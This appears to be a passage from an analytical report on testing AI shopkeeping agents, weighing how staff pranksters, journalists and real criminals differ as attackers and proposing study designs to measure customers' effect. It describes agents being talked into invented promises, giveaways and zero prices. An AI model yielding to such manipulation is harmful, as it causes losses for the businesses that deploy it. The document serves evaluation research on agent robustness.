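The television application's overall score was worse in ordinary use, but this is weak evidence that ordinary users were at greater risk. The annotators who read the conversations scored ordinary use slightly better, at 3.58 against 3.75 (lower is better). The overall score was worse because of the testers' own ratings, which NIST collected with different questionnaires for the two groups. The ordinary users also knew they were in a test and were following instructions, so the pilot can't show how they would have behaved if they hadn't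 known.

### Why employees are not the worst case

A determined criminal could do more harm than any of the employees. An employee who persuades an agent to give away a tungsten cube gets a good story and has little use for a second cube, whereas a thief would come back for more goods to resell.

Employees also reported flaws to the researchers, or exploited them in a channel the researchers could read. A trick worth $200, like the invented promise at Anthropic, costs the shop $200 if an employee uses it once and then reports it, but $6,000 if a thief keeps it secret and uses it every day for a month. Employees had reasons to hold back, too, because colleagues knew who they were and they could have been fired for serious theft. A thief with Ben's $48,987 of credit would have tried to spend it before anyone noticed.

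In the worked example, the shop with 2% adversarial contacts makes a profit of $1,310 per 1,000 contacts. A single thief among those 1,000 could wipe out the profit by taking that much. A staff trial might never include such a person, so it could underestimate a public shop's average loss even if it greatly overestimated the share of adversarial contacts.

Criminals have an interest in deceiving AI agents. In December 2026, *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, warned that fraudsters now need to fool only the AI that people ask for help. It cited a 370% increase in British fraud reports that identified AI as an enabler. But those reports can also include cases where criminals used AI to deceive people, so the increase doesn't show how many criminals would attack a shopkeeping agent.

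Criminals also care more than employees or journalists about whether an attack is worth their time. A thief would probably ignore a refrigerator full of drinks and look for an agent that sold gold or electronics. Employees and journalists may therefore find flaws in a small shop that no thief would bother to attack. A trial in such a shop reveals little about how professional criminals would behave if the goods were valuable.

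### How could someone measure the customers' effect?

Several changes to the trials would help separate the customers' effect from the agent's. The table lists the main difficulties of each change.

| Design | What it could measure | Cost | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same agent at staff and other sites | Difference between groups of customers | Running several shops | Few sites |
| Telling only some sites about the study | Reactivity | Ethical review and more sites | Consent; news can spread |
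| Private and shared channels | Spillover | Mostly software | Colleagues talk in person |
| Coders who don't know the site | Adversarial share | Many hours of reading | Intent is often unclear |
| Results for each customer | Whether a few people cause most losses | Little, if records exist | Privacy; unpaid goods are hard to trace |
| Simulated customers | Effect of a chosen adversarial share | Computing | Simulated people differ from real ones |

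The most direct test would put the same agent, with the same instructions and budget, in AI companies and in other workplaces, such as accountancy firms or hospitals. The number of sites would matter more than the number of customers, because people who share a channel influence one another. With three shops of each kind, even if the type of workplace made no difference, all three at AI companies would do worse than all three elsewhere one time in 20 by chance. With two shops of each kind, the equivalent result would happen one time in six. Even a clear result would not show whether the cause was the employees' playfulness, their income or their knowledge of models.

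To measure reactivity, the organisers could tell customers at some sites that researchers were studying the agent's mistakes, and at other sites describe it only as an AI shopkeeper. Testing Petersson's claim would require a third group that didn't know about the AI at all, which raises the problem of consent. NIST's *ARIA Program Companion Document* requires all tests with users to follow rules for research on people and to be approved before anyone takes part. The organisers could tell everyone that their messages might be used for research and explain the exact purpose afterwards, but even a general notice may change how people behave.

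Spillover would be easier to study within one office. The organisers could randomly give half the customers private conversations with the agent and put the rest in a shared channel. The two groups would need separate prices and discount codes, since otherwise one person who persuaded the agent to set every price to zero would affect both. Colleagues also couldn't see a bad deal in a private conversation and warn the agent about it, so any difference between the groups could reflect both copied tricks and warnings.

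To estimate the adversarial share, people could read the messages and judge what each customer intended, without knowing where the customer worked or whether the shop lost money. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) divides contacts into benign, out-of-scope, abusive and malicious ones, according to the purpose of the agent that receives them. Using these categories would help people avoid counting every strange request as an attack. For example, a request for a tungsten cube would be benign in Anthropic's shop, where the agent could stock unusual goods, but out of scope for a machine that sold only drinks.

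The reading would take a lot of work. In NIST's pilot, seven annotators made 1,582 annotations of 508 conversations. In 111 of 741 judgements (15%), they could not decide whether an application had violated a rule. Intent can be even harder to judge. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), annotators interpreting users' intent and possible harm reached an agreement score of 0.453, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

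Using a language model as the coder would be cheaper but could introduce new errors. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues checked a sample of agents' work, two human experts agreed 94% of the time. The humans judged 72% of the cases unsafe, while GPT-4.1 flagged only 36%. Newer models may do better, but researchers would still need to check them against people. Researchers could also ask customers at the end of a trial how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked, as NIST asked its attackers.

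Publishing results for each customer might be the easiest improvement, because Anthropic's shop already had software for tracking customers and orders. An anonymous list showing how often each customer contacted the shop, what they spent and what discounts they got would show whether a few people caused most of the losses. Colleagues in a small office might recognise the person who bought six cubes, so the companies might have to publish ranges instead of exact figures.

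Of these designs, only a simulation would let researchers set the adversarial share exactly. They could run the same agent many times at each of several shares, such as 0%, 2%, 16% and 30%. *What Makes a Sale?* (2026) already provides simulated buyers with different personalities, and Zhang's scripts could supply some of the tricks. The runs at 0% would be essential, because agents can fail even when no customer is adversarial. In *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), seven models ran a simulated supermarket, and only a few lasted the full 180 days.

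But simulated customers may be too well behaved. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users were more polite than real ones and asked more questions. A simulated prankster who politely accepted a refusal would make the agent look safer than it was. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) adds that automatic scores can differ from real people's judgments of whether an agent has completed its task. Andon Labs could make its simulated pranksters more realistic by basing them on messages from the office machines, but the pranksters would then have the habits of people who work at AI companies.
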